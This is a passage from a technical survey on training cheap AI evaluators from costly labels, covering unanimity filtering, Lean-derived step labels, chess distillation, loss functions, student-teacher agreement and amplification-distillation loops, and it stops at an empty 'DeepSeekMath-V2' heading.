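The team's investigation produces much more than a number. The table shows four things the laboratory could store from it, with the report on the new training method as an example.

| Form of label | Example | What the evaluator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 out of 10 | How good the report is overall | Gives no reason for the score |
| Preference | Worse than another report on the same question | Which of two reports is better | Both reports may be bad |
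| Written critique | Copies of test questions remained in the training data | What kind of flaw to look for | Hard to grade automatically |
| Marks on each step | The division of the data is the first faulty step | Where the flaw is | Some flaws are not in any one step |

An evaluator trained on scores or preferences can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose the report that scored 3 has both duplicated questions and untidy charts. Either flaw could explain the score, and the evaluator would need many other reports to learn which one did, whereas a critique identifies the flaw directly.

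*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Experts and 11 models judged the same 888 AI-written proofs. The share of invalid proofs that models correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower, on average, when their explanation also had to match the experts' than when only the verdict counted.

Labelling individual steps requires a rule for which error counts as decisive. Wu and colleagues marked only the first wrong step, since later steps build on it. Kong and colleagues had experts read to the end, because AI-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the fatal error. The experts marked recoverable errors, such as slips in notation, separately from the first fatal one. They also wrote a full analysis and suggested corrections. In a research report, a mislabelled chart might come long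 before the mistake that invalidates the result, so a label that stopped at the chart would train the evaluator to treat a minor error as decisive.

A laboratory can store the agents' reasoning without training the evaluator to reproduce it word for word. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tried training their evaluator to reproduce the written reasoning of the models that had labelled its data. The quality of the evaluator's reasoning fell, probably because it picked up the labellers' stylistic quirks, so they ended up using only the verdicts. Keeping the full record is still sensible, because a laboratory can turn a critique into a score later but cannot recover a critique from a score.

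### Keeping only unanimous labels

Yang and colleagues wanted a large training set of competition proofs, each labelled correct or incorrect, without paying people to check every proof. They divided the proofs into slices, each combining one source of problems, one proof-writing model and one way of prompting it. For example, the model might write a proof from scratch, rephrase a published one, or fill in key steps the researchers had hidden in a published one.

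Each proof got five judgments, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, and the judges' labels had to match theirs at least 75%, 80% and 90% of the time. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded the whole slice.

Of the 30 audited slices of AI-written proofs, 18 passed, and in those the labels matched the human verdicts 94.3% of the time on average. Auditing took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with at least 1,200 for checking everything. About 15,000 of the 20,904 examples in the final set came from these AI-written proofs, and most of the rest were human-written proofs with known labels. If the 5.7% of labels that didn't match were random errors, they would raise the number of labels needed by only about 27%. But each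 audit was small, so a slice that barely passed could have a true match rate of about 79%.

Training raised the accuracy of the largest evaluator, which has 32 billion parameters, from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs that people had labelled, including some on which the judges had disagreed. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models that had labelled its training data, scored about 74.5% each. An evaluator can therefore outperform the individual judges it learned from, if the laboratory combines and filters their verdicts first. Using fewer ways of prompting for proofs lowered the smallest evaluator's accuracy from 76.8% to 69.9%, although this also removed two thirds of its training data.

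Unanimous cases tend to be easy, so keeping only those removes most of the hard ones. Suppose that 80 of every 100 proofs are easy and 20 are hard, and that five independent judges are each right 95% of the time on easy proofs and 60% of the time on hard ones. All five agree on 77% of the easy proofs (0.95⁵) but only 9% of the hard ones (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), which leaves about 62 easy proofs and 2 hard ones. The labels are now 99.7% correct, but hard proofs have fallen from 20% of the data to less than 3%, so the evaluator gets almost no training on the proofs for which the laboratory needs it most.

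The audit records contain signs of this. People checked 861 proofs, but the match rates cover only 657, apparently because the judges disagreed on the rest. Auditing also removed a larger share of the difficult material. Proofs with filled-in steps contain errors that are harder to notice and more like human mistakes, and 7 of the 11 slices of these proofs failed the audit, compared with 5 of the other 19 slices.

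Unanimous judgments can also be wrong. In one slice of filled-in proofs, all five judgments rejected 14 of the proofs that people checked, but people agreed with only 43% of those rejections. The slice was removed after this human audit. A laboratory that relied on unanimity alone would have kept these labels and trained its evaluator to reject sound proofs.

A laboratory with a team of agents would do better to have the team label the reports on which quick judges disagree than to discard them with a unanimity filter. It can accept the unanimous labels after an audit like this one.

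### Marking steps with a proof checker

A program can supply some labels that would otherwise need an expert. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language. Translating finished proofs into Lean is difficult, so they had the model write both versions at once.

1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, tries to prove a theorem. It writes each step as a sentence together with the same step in Lean's formal language. It never sees Lean's response, so it cannot repair its mistakes or hide them.
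2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. Every step before the first failure counts as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second call to a model decides whether the failure lies in the mathematics or only in the formal code. It may repair the code once. It also checks that the sentences match the formal steps.
4. The evaluator trains on the sentences and their marks and never sees the formal code.

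The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems and ended with 10,634 proofs and 152,005 marked steps, without human labels. They had to remove accidental clues. In an earlier version of the procedure, 55.2% of the incorrect proofs contained a word such as "unjustified" or "invalid" at the first error, so an evaluator could have learned to look for those words instead of checking the argument. With the procedure above, the figure was 2.3%.

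The procedure's "correct" labels were more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 proofs without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of the 52 labeled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Often the mathematics was fine and only the formal code had failed. The researchers removed the types of failure where this was most common, but in each of the two largest remaining types, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps labeled faulty to be sound. This looks more like a systematic error than a random one, since sound steps that are awkward to write in Lean will keep getting the wrong label. However, the reviewer was a single AI model and may have missed some real errors.

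Despite these faults, a 4-billion-parameter model learned a lot from the marks. The table compares it with the same model trained for equally long on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human marks on solutions to mathematics problems. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | Human marks (PRM800K) | Lean marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's own test proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
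| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The human marks were better only on ProcessBench, which has short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train on the same proofs with marks from an LLM judge, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean. The practical benefit was also small when the evaluator picked the best of 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem. Its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

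The researchers suggest using test suites for code or simulators for science in the same way. For instance, an agent could pair each numerical claim in a research report with a script that recomputes it. But a script can also fail because of a missing file or an outdated software library, so the laboratory would need a reliable way to distinguish those failures from false claims.

### Buying labels where the evaluator is unsure

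Kong and colleagues did the opposite of keeping only unanimous cases. They wanted a verifier for university-level proofs and paid experts to label the ones on which an existing model kept changing its verdict. They measured this by entropy. If the model accepts a proof in a fraction p of its attempts, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of the model's verdicts on a proof is 1 if the model accepts the proof half the time, about 0.54 if it accepts the proof in seven of eight attempts, and 0 if it always gives the same verdict. The researchers collected about 2,000 expert labels, mostly for proofs with high entropy.

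Many of these proofs were wrong, and a verifier that trains mostly on wrong proofs learns to reject too many proofs. The researchers therefore had models repair faulty proofs by following the experts' suggested corrections. They kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged correct. The next table shows the verifier's results on 94 proofs it had not seen in training. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low.

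| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and explanations | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With extra difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as well | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight readings accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
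| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding good explanations along with correct verdicts helped a little. The extra difficult proofs made the verifier better at spotting errors, but it then rejected over 40% of valid proofs, and its combined score fell. Adding the repaired proofs brought by far the largest improvement, almost 13 points. Smaller differences of two or three points could be chance, since there were only 94 test proofs.

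A laboratory that sends its most suspicious reports to the team will face the same imbalance, because most of them will get low scores. It could have agents fix the flaws the team found and add the corrected reports to the training set. In the example, the corrected script would remove duplicates before dividing the data, and the text would say that the method has no effect. Each corrected report would differ from the original mainly in the flaw, which may help the evaluator learn to notice it. The new labels would need checking too. Kong and colleagues relied on AI models to check the repaired proofs, and one of those models, GPT-5.5, accepted about a fifth of the invalid proofs in the table.

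## Training the cheap evaluator

In distillation, researchers often call the cheap evaluator the student and the source of its labels the teacher. The laboratory needs to know how much of a day's investigation the student can reproduce in one short reading. Research reports are poorly suited to testing this, because nobody can measure their quality precisely.

### Chess without search

Chess is an older case where researchers could measure both what a student saved and what it lost. A chess program such as Stockfish judges a position by searching through many possible continuations and evaluating where they lead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the result of this search from the position alone.

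The training data came from 10 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess, with about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of the program about 24 years. Given a position and a move, the network predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, it does this for every legal move and picks the one with the best prediction, without working through the opponent's replies.

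The table compares networks of three sizes with their teacher. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and each puzzle has a known sequence of winning moves.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

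Only about 1% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the networks could not have memorised most of the answers. The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, compared with 1.5 seconds for the teacher. This made it roughly 27 times faster, but its rating was 412 points lower than the teacher's. By the standard rating formula, a player that much weaker is expected to score about 9% of the points in a match.

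Giving Stockfish more time to label each move did not improve the student. Ruoss and colleagues trained their smallest network on a tenth of the games and varied how long Stockfish spent on each move. The network solved 84.0% of the puzzles with labels that took 50 milliseconds each and 83.3% with labels that took 500 milliseconds. A student this small probably could not reproduce the corrections that the longer search made. Agents that inspect a report's code may find a fatal flaw rather than a small correction, so longer investigations could help a student more there. But a laboratory would still need to check that its student can learn what the longer investigations add to the labels.

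Strong players who reviewed the largest network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of its losses to other programs. In one game, it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost a piece to a single pawn move. In another, it gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and the reviewers agreed with Stockfish. The network's own evaluation reversed on the next move, so a search one move deep might have prevented the mistake.

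Two other weaknesses came from the data. Stockfish's labels gave every forced win a 100% chance, however many moves it took, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains only the current position. The researchers had to add rules outside the network to handle both problems.

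These results are no longer current. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a similar network trained on the newer Stockfish 17. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network that plays at grandmaster level without search, but it learned from games against itself instead of from Stockfish's scores.

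### From a verdict to a training signal

A language model learns to predict verdicts in much the same way as the chess network.

1. The model reads an item, such as a research report, and gives each possible verdict a probability.
2. The training program compares these probabilities with the label and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction is.
3. It changes each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.
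4. It repeats this over all the labelled items, usually several times, and the developer tests the result on items held back from training.

The formula for the loss depends on what the laboratory stored. Suppose each of the 50 agents votes on whether a report is sound, and 35 of them fail it. The laboratory can train on the shares of the vote, 0.7 and 0.3, with a loss called cross-entropy:

L = −Σ qₖ · log pₖ, summed over the possible verdicts k,

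where qₖ is the share of votes for verdict k and pₖ is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "fail" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.61, the lowest possible for this report. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.95 it is 0.93, so the model pays for being more certain than the panel. Training on the majority verdict alone would push it towards certainty on every report and would treat a vote of 26 to 24 like a unanimous one. Still, a 70% share of the vote is not a 70% chance of being right, since the agents may share their errors.

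A developer can treat each score from 1 to 10 as a separate verdict, but plain cross-entropy then ignores how far a wrong score is from the label. If the label is 3, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes on 4 or on 10. The developer can correct this by spreading the label over neighbouring scores, for example 60% on 3 and 20% each on 2 and 4. Ruoss and colleagues smoothed their labels this way. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tests the same technique on their chess data and reports that it closed the gap on puzzles between the largest network and AlphaZero, a program that searches. In Ruoss and colleagues' own comparison, which used a small network, smoothing raised the share of puzzles solved only from 80.6% to 82.0%.

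For preferences, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss. The model gives each report a single number r, and the difference between two reports' numbers determines the predicted chance that the first is better:

P(A is better than B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the team preferred A, the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). When r_A = 2 and r_B = 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the two numbers are swapped, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding 5 to every report's number would not change the differences or the loss, so the numbers are only meaningful relative to each other.

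Written critiques need no special formula, because language models already learn by predicting text one token at a time. If the critique consists of the tokens w₁ to w_T and x is the report, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

If a 400-token critique ends with a one-token score, the score contributes only one of the 400 terms in the loss. The model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning how the team phrases its criticism, without getting better at finding faults. A student that copies long texts may also pick up traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the verdict.

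The chess experiments also give some evidence about which labels are most useful for training. Two networks were each trained on 40 million examples. The one trained to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances in a position was rated 264 points higher than the one trained to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. The researchers suspect that recording only the preferred move discards too much information, such as how close the alternatives were. A laboratory that records only which of two reports won would discard similar information.

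### Rewarding the right verdict

All of these losses train the student to match a target output. A developer can instead let the student produce its own reasoning and reward it for reaching the teacher's verdict. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a judge this way and then used it to train a policy. They call the whole method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. They based the judge's training on *J1* (2025), an earlier recipe for teaching judges to reason.

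1. The policy, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check.
2. A much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers kept a balanced set of 18,774 examples.
3. The judge, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict eight times for each example. Each attempt earned 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if not.
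4. The training program made the reasoning in the rewarded attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely.

The program compares the eight attempts at each example. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A student therefore learns nothing from a costly label it can never match, such as one that depends on a fault it cannot see.

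The student does not have to imitate anyone's style, but it gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for sound reasoning. With only two possible verdicts, guessing earns the reward half the time. Kong and colleagues found that models often reject invalid proofs for the wrong reason, which suggests that this happens in practice. A scale from 1 to 10 makes lucky guesses rarer, but if only an exact match earns a reward, a student that answers 4 when the label is 3 gets no more than one that answers 10.

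Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the small policy with several sources of reward, none of which had access to a reference answer. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics contests and its accuracy on a set of physics problems.

| Source of reward | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original policy) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model that outputs only a number | 36.1% | 16.2% |
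| GPT-OSS-120B, which had labelled the judge's training data | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B before training as a judge | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-32B after training as a judge | 43.4% | 18.8% |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using a large model that reasons before it answers, and training that model as a judge added 1.5 points. AceMath-7B is smaller and was trained on different data, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The trained judge gave better rewards than the model that labelled its training data. It was trained on answers from this policy, and Aggarwal and colleagues report that judges trained on other models' answers gave worse signals.

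Prompting a model to reason is not always better than training it on preferences. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) found that prompted judges fell 9% to 36% behind Bradley-Terry reward models on tasks like those in the reward models' training data. The paper proposed training judges on their own reasoning. Reasoning also costs money each time the evaluator runs. A judge that writes a page before every verdict is much cheaper than 50 agents, but a policy's training run may need millions of those pages.

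### How closely a student matches its teacher

The clearest published figures come from How2Judge, a model that checks whether another model's step-by-step instructions for everyday tasks contain a critical failure, meaning something that would keep the reader from reaching the goal. Chang, Lo and colleagues built it for *How2Everything* (2026). They collected 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts on instructions written by 14 models, then trained Qwen 3 8B to predict them.

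Three people also labelled 200 sets of instructions. GPT-5, the teacher, matched their majority verdict on 83.0%, and How2Judge, the student, matched it on 80.5%. The two models agreed with each other on 90.5%. Since every verdict is either "failure" or "no failure", these percentages imply that both models disagreed with the majority on 13.5% of the sets.

| | How2Judge right | How2Judge wrong |
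|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 154 | 12 |
| GPT-5 wrong | 7 | 27 |

Here "right" means agreeing with the human majority, which can itself be mistaken. How2Judge scored only 2.5 points below its teacher, GPT-5, but it repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 mistakes, avoided the other 7 and added 12 of its own. Some of the 27 may be items that any model would get wrong, but the overlap is also what one would expect if How2Judge had learned systematic errors from GPT-5's labels.

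GPT-5's verdicts were already cheap. Judging 7,000 sets of instructions cost about $15, so the 73,000 labels would have cost roughly $160. Chang and colleagues distilled GPT-5's quick judgments into a faster model, so their results are weaker evidence about whether a student model could imitate a team that spends a day on each item.

Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), does more work per verdict. It combines the scores of many reward models and LLM judges, weighting them by estimated accuracy, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. When it picked the best of many answers by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, its choices were correct 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics tests. The researchers then trained a 400-million-parameter model on the combined scores, and it kept nearly all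 of the full system's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computation. Weaver's judges all worked from the question and the answer, so the small model had the same evidence they did.

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve a panel's discussion as well as its verdict. Several large models judged pairs of chatbot answers, discussed their disagreements and, if they still did not agree, left the decision to a final judge. In one example, both answers were that 20 shirts would take 16 hours to dry in the sun because 5 shirts take 4 hours. One panel member pointed out that the shirts dry at the same time, and the panel eventually judged the two wrong answers to be tied.

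The researchers started with 20,000 pairs that people had already labelled and kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdicts matched the human ones. They trained Qwen3-14B to write every speaker's part in such a discussion. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final verdict and 0.5 for a wrong one if most speakers had been right before the discussion misled them. Other rewards were for the discussion's quality, efficiency and format.

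They also compared several kinds of training data on the same model. In both tests, the judge must pick the better of two answers, and RM-Bench focuses on subtle differences in content.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Independent evaluations with a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
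| Panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3% | 87.5% |

On RM-Bench, training on discussions added 7.5 points over training on verdicts alone. But Yang and colleagues found that, for proofs, imitating the labellers' reasoning made their evaluator's reasoning worse. The results may differ because Qian and colleagues used human labels to discard every discussion that ended in the wrong verdict, which a laboratory could not do without knowing the correct verdicts.

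The panel scored 94.5% on RewardBench, about 3 points more than the student. Its models have 260 billion parameters in total, compared with the student's 14 billion. But the student was only about twice as fast, taking 1.5 minutes to judge 100 pairs while the panel took 2.9, largely because the student wrote out every speaker's part.

A student can be ordinary code instead of a neural network. *Codifying the Judge* distills Claude Opus 4.6 into 80 small programs that compare two answers, which the model wrote according to ten rubrics. A program for logical coherence might measure how much the vocabulary changes between parts of an answer and subtract points for signs of contradiction or an abrupt ending. Each program can abstain when the two answers' scores are close, and the researchers discarded programs that did worse than chance on a small labelled set.

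The best programs, fewer than twenty per dataset, picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average over five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. They were about as accurate as a language model with 13 billion parameters and ran 47 times as fast. Their code is readable, and it mostly measures word counts, similarity and structure. The programs came within 8 points of GPT-5, which suggests that surface features account for much of the difference between good and bad answers in these datasets, but such features may not reveal a hidden flaw in a research report.

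### Evidence the student never sees

In chess, the network's input contained everything Stockfish used to compare two moves, apart from the history of the game, so the network lacked only Stockfish's computation. A student that reads research reports also lacks some of the evidence behind the scores. For example, the team gave the report on the new training method a 3 because of the result an agent got when it reran the code with the duplicate questions removed, and that result isn't in the report.

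The best that any student can do in this situation is to average over what the investigation might have found. If x is the report, e is a possible finding and y is the verdict, the ideal prediction is

P(y | x) = Σ P(e | x) · P(y | x, e), summed over the possible findings e.

Suppose the team examines 100 similar reports and fails 20 of them because of faults that appear only in the code. If nothing in the text of the reports hints at these faults, the ideal student gives every report a 20% chance of failing. With a 50% cutoff, it passes all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but it misses every fault the laboratory paid the team to find.

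The text usually contains some hint of the fault. Suppose 50 of the reports describe their data preparation in a single sentence, and 15 of the 20 faulty reports are among them. The student will learn to give those 50 a 30% chance of failing and the rest 10%. These estimates are correct and would help the laboratory decide which reports to investigate. But they reflect only how briefly a report describes its data preparation. More labels would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which of the 50 reports are faulty.

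Training on critiques can also teach the student to report repeat experiments that nobody ran. For example, the team might write in a critique that the error rate stayed at 20% after an agent corrected the script and retrained the model. The student's training data includes this sentence and the report, but not the run. Before training, the laboratory could rewrite these critiques to name the check to make, such as whether the authors removed duplicates before splitting the data, and leave out its result.

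The laboratory could also give the student some of the evidence. How2Judge benefits from this because it reads reference steps from a web page alongside the instructions it judges. In one case, a model explained how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days that the other owners have to respond. The reference steps let a judge notice the omission without having to know the law or look it up. For research reports, the laboratory could attach the code, or the output of a quick script that counts questions appearing in both the training and the test data. This helps only with faults that somebody has thought to check for.

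Another option is to send uncertain items to a more expensive judge. *Codifying the Judge* sends a pair of answers to a language model when the programs abstain or disagree. With a 7-billion-parameter judge as the fallback, the combination was 5 points more accurate than that judge alone and handled 2.9 times as many pairs per second. A laboratory could have the team investigate every report that the student gives at least a 30% chance of failing. In the example above, the team would investigate half the reports, find 15 of the 20 faults and miss the other five.

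### Outside the training domain

Even a student that has all the evidence may learn rules that hold only for its training items. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest chess network on Fischer random chess, which uses the normal rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Its rating against other programs on Lichess fell from 2054 to 1539. Stockfish's search would work just as well from an unusual starting position, so the network had learned to approximate the search's results on ordinary positions without learning the procedure.

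Judges of language-model answers have a similar problem. Qian and colleagues tested two 70-billion-parameter models, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 and a specialised judge, Self-Taught Evaluator. On RewardBench, the specialised judge scored 90.5% and Llama 84.5%. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, both scored 63.1%. Another specialised judge of the same size did somewhat better, at 65.8%. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as subject, but difficulty alone does not explain why Self-Taught Evaluator lost its advantage over Llama.

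Aggarwal and colleagues found the same pattern among verifiers that decide whether an answer matches a reference. They collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed about a complicated answer, such as an equation or a matrix. Four verifiers trained specifically for this task agreed with people on 82% to 92% of these cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model without that training, agreed on 92.3%, slightly more than the best of the four.

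One of the four verifiers could still be useful on familiar kinds of problems. When the researchers used it to train a policy on problems with mostly numerical answers, the policy averaged 29.9% across their tests, compared with 30.5% when GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier. When they trained on problems with complicated answers, the policy averaged 9.5% with the specialised verifier and 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B. The untrained policy had scored 13.3%, so training with the specialised verifier made it worse. Testing this verifier only on numerical answers would have given little reason to expect that result.

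A few new labels can recover some of the loss. Qian and colleagues gave their judge 200 to 500 additional panel discussions from datasets related to each test. Its score on JudgeBench rose from 74.5% to 77.9%, and adding more than 500 examples helped little. Producing the discussions still required running the full panel. A laboratory that moves from machine-learning reports to biology reports would likewise have to pay its team for new labels and check the student on biology reports before relying on its scores.

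### Training on a corpus of experiments

A more ambitious proposal is to train a foundation model for oversight. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This one would learn from a large corpus of experiments as well as from final verdicts. Each record would contain the report or AI system under study, the change or measurement made, and the result. The model would learn to predict the result from the rest of the record.

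The laboratory's costly evaluations already contain such records. Recomputing 40 claims for each of 1,000 reports would give 40,000 results in addition to the 1,000 scores. Most of these results come from running code, so they depend less on the agents' opinions than a score out of 10 does. The proof steps marked by Lean in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' work are similar records for mathematics.

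Some evidence from chess suggests that more labels per item would help. Ruoss and colleagues got about 29 times as many labels by scoring every legal move as by scoring each position once. A network trained on the move scores played 235 rating points better than one trained on the position scores from the same one million games. The advantage disappeared when both networks had the same number of labels, which suggests that it came from the extra labels. Scoring every move also took far more of Stockfish's time in total.

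Such a model could also help choose what to check when evidence is missing. Given a new report, it might predict that removing duplicate questions has a 60% chance of changing the main result, while recomputing the averages has a 2% chance. The laboratory could then run only the first check and use its result to score the report. This would take more work than a single reading but far less than 50 agents working for a day.

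The model would learn only from the kinds of experiments in its corpus. If agents rarely test for a certain fault, the corpus will contain few records of it, and the model will seldom suggest checking for it. The corpus also needs records of checks that found nothing wrong, for the same reason that Kong and colleagues added repaired proofs to their training set. Chess also had fixed rules and a program that could produce 15.3 billion labels, while experiments on research reports are slow, varied and sometimes impossible to compare. Philosophical reports would yield hardly any experiments to record.

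## Repeating the cycle with a better evaluator

Once a laboratory has trained a cheap evaluator, it can give it to the next costly team. Suppose the evaluator learned from the first 1,000 labels that reports with only one sentence on data preparation often contain a hidden fault. In the second round, the 50 agents run the evaluator on each new report before they start, and they put more effort into the reports it scores low. They spend less time finding familiar faults, which leaves more time for unfamiliar ones. If their verdicts are better than the first set, the laboratory trains a second evaluator on them and gives it to the third team.

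The loop works only if the team of agents judges more accurately than the evaluator that helps it. If the agents merely repeat the evaluator's predictions, a new evaluator trained on their labels will learn those same predictions, including the mistakes. Any improvement has to come from the extra work the agents do, such as reading the report more times or rerunning its code.

### Amplification and distillation as an algorithm

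In 2018, Christiano and colleagues described amplification and distillation as a procedure for training a model to answer questions. They call the model X and the person who directs it H. The amplified system is H working with several copies of X. The procedure runs four processes at the same time.

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. H breaks a question into subquestions, X answers each one, and H combines the results into an answer. A program records every step.
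2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the results.
3. H′ takes over H's role and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on those questions and answers, and learns to give the final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can correctly answer only the questions that need no help from X. X learns to answer those. H can then answer questions that split into these easy ones, X learns to answer them too, and so on. H′ saves labour because learning how H splits questions takes far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions.

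Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five artificial tasks. In one, X receives a list of where a shuffle moves each of 64 items and has to output where an item ends up after many repetitions of that shuffle. To find an item's place after 12 shuffles, H asks where it is after 6, then asks where an item starting there would be after 6 more. A short program acted as H and always split the questions correctly.

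X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. The procedure used the splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on hard questions than X was on easier ones, because it needed several right answers from X to produce one of its own. For example, if X is right on 99% of questions about 6 shuffles and its errors are independent, the system is right on about 98% of questions about 12 shuffles. Even if X then copied the system perfectly, the system would be right on about 96% of questions about 24 shuffles.

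In the artificial tasks, H could also ask basic questions, such as where one shuffle moves an item, and always got the correct answer. Most real tasks lack this safeguard. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They argue that the splitting need not be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. But X also loses some accuracy whenever it imitates the combined system, so a small gain may be lost in training.

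The paper's example of a real task is an evaluation that compares two designs for a public transit system. Copies of X would estimate costs, predict how many people would use each design and look for risks. H would then decide how much each consideration matters, and X would gradually learn those value judgements along with the facts.

### AlphaZero and the rules of a game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi, is the clearest success of such a loop. Its neural network estimates the likely result from a given position and the most promising moves. A search then explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network gives a player a 60% chance of winning but the search finds a strong reply for the opponent, the estimate might fall to 35%.

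The program plays whole games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. The network's estimates improve because it learns from the games of a stronger player, the network combined with search. The next search starts from the improved network and reaches better conclusions with the same amount of work. Ruoss and colleagues, by contrast, distilled Stockfish's evaluations into their chess networks once and never used the networks to help Stockfish produce better labels.

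AlphaZero has an advantage over a team of agents because the rules of the game determine who won. If the network overrates a position, the program will tend to lose games from it, and those losses enter the training data. Near the end of a game, the search often reaches finished positions whose value is certain. The network learns to judge the positions just before them, and over many rounds this accuracy spreads to earlier stages. The rules also determine the exact result of each move, so the search doesn't have to predict it.

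Christiano and colleagues say this outside standard is the main difference between AlphaZero's method and theirs. In their scheme, only H's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines what counts as a good answer. The agents that evaluate research reports fall between these two cases. They can settle some facts by running code, but whether a report deserves a 3 or a 6 is still their opinion. If the team and the evaluator share a mistaken opinion, nothing in the loop will reveal the mistake.

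### DeepSeekMath-V2

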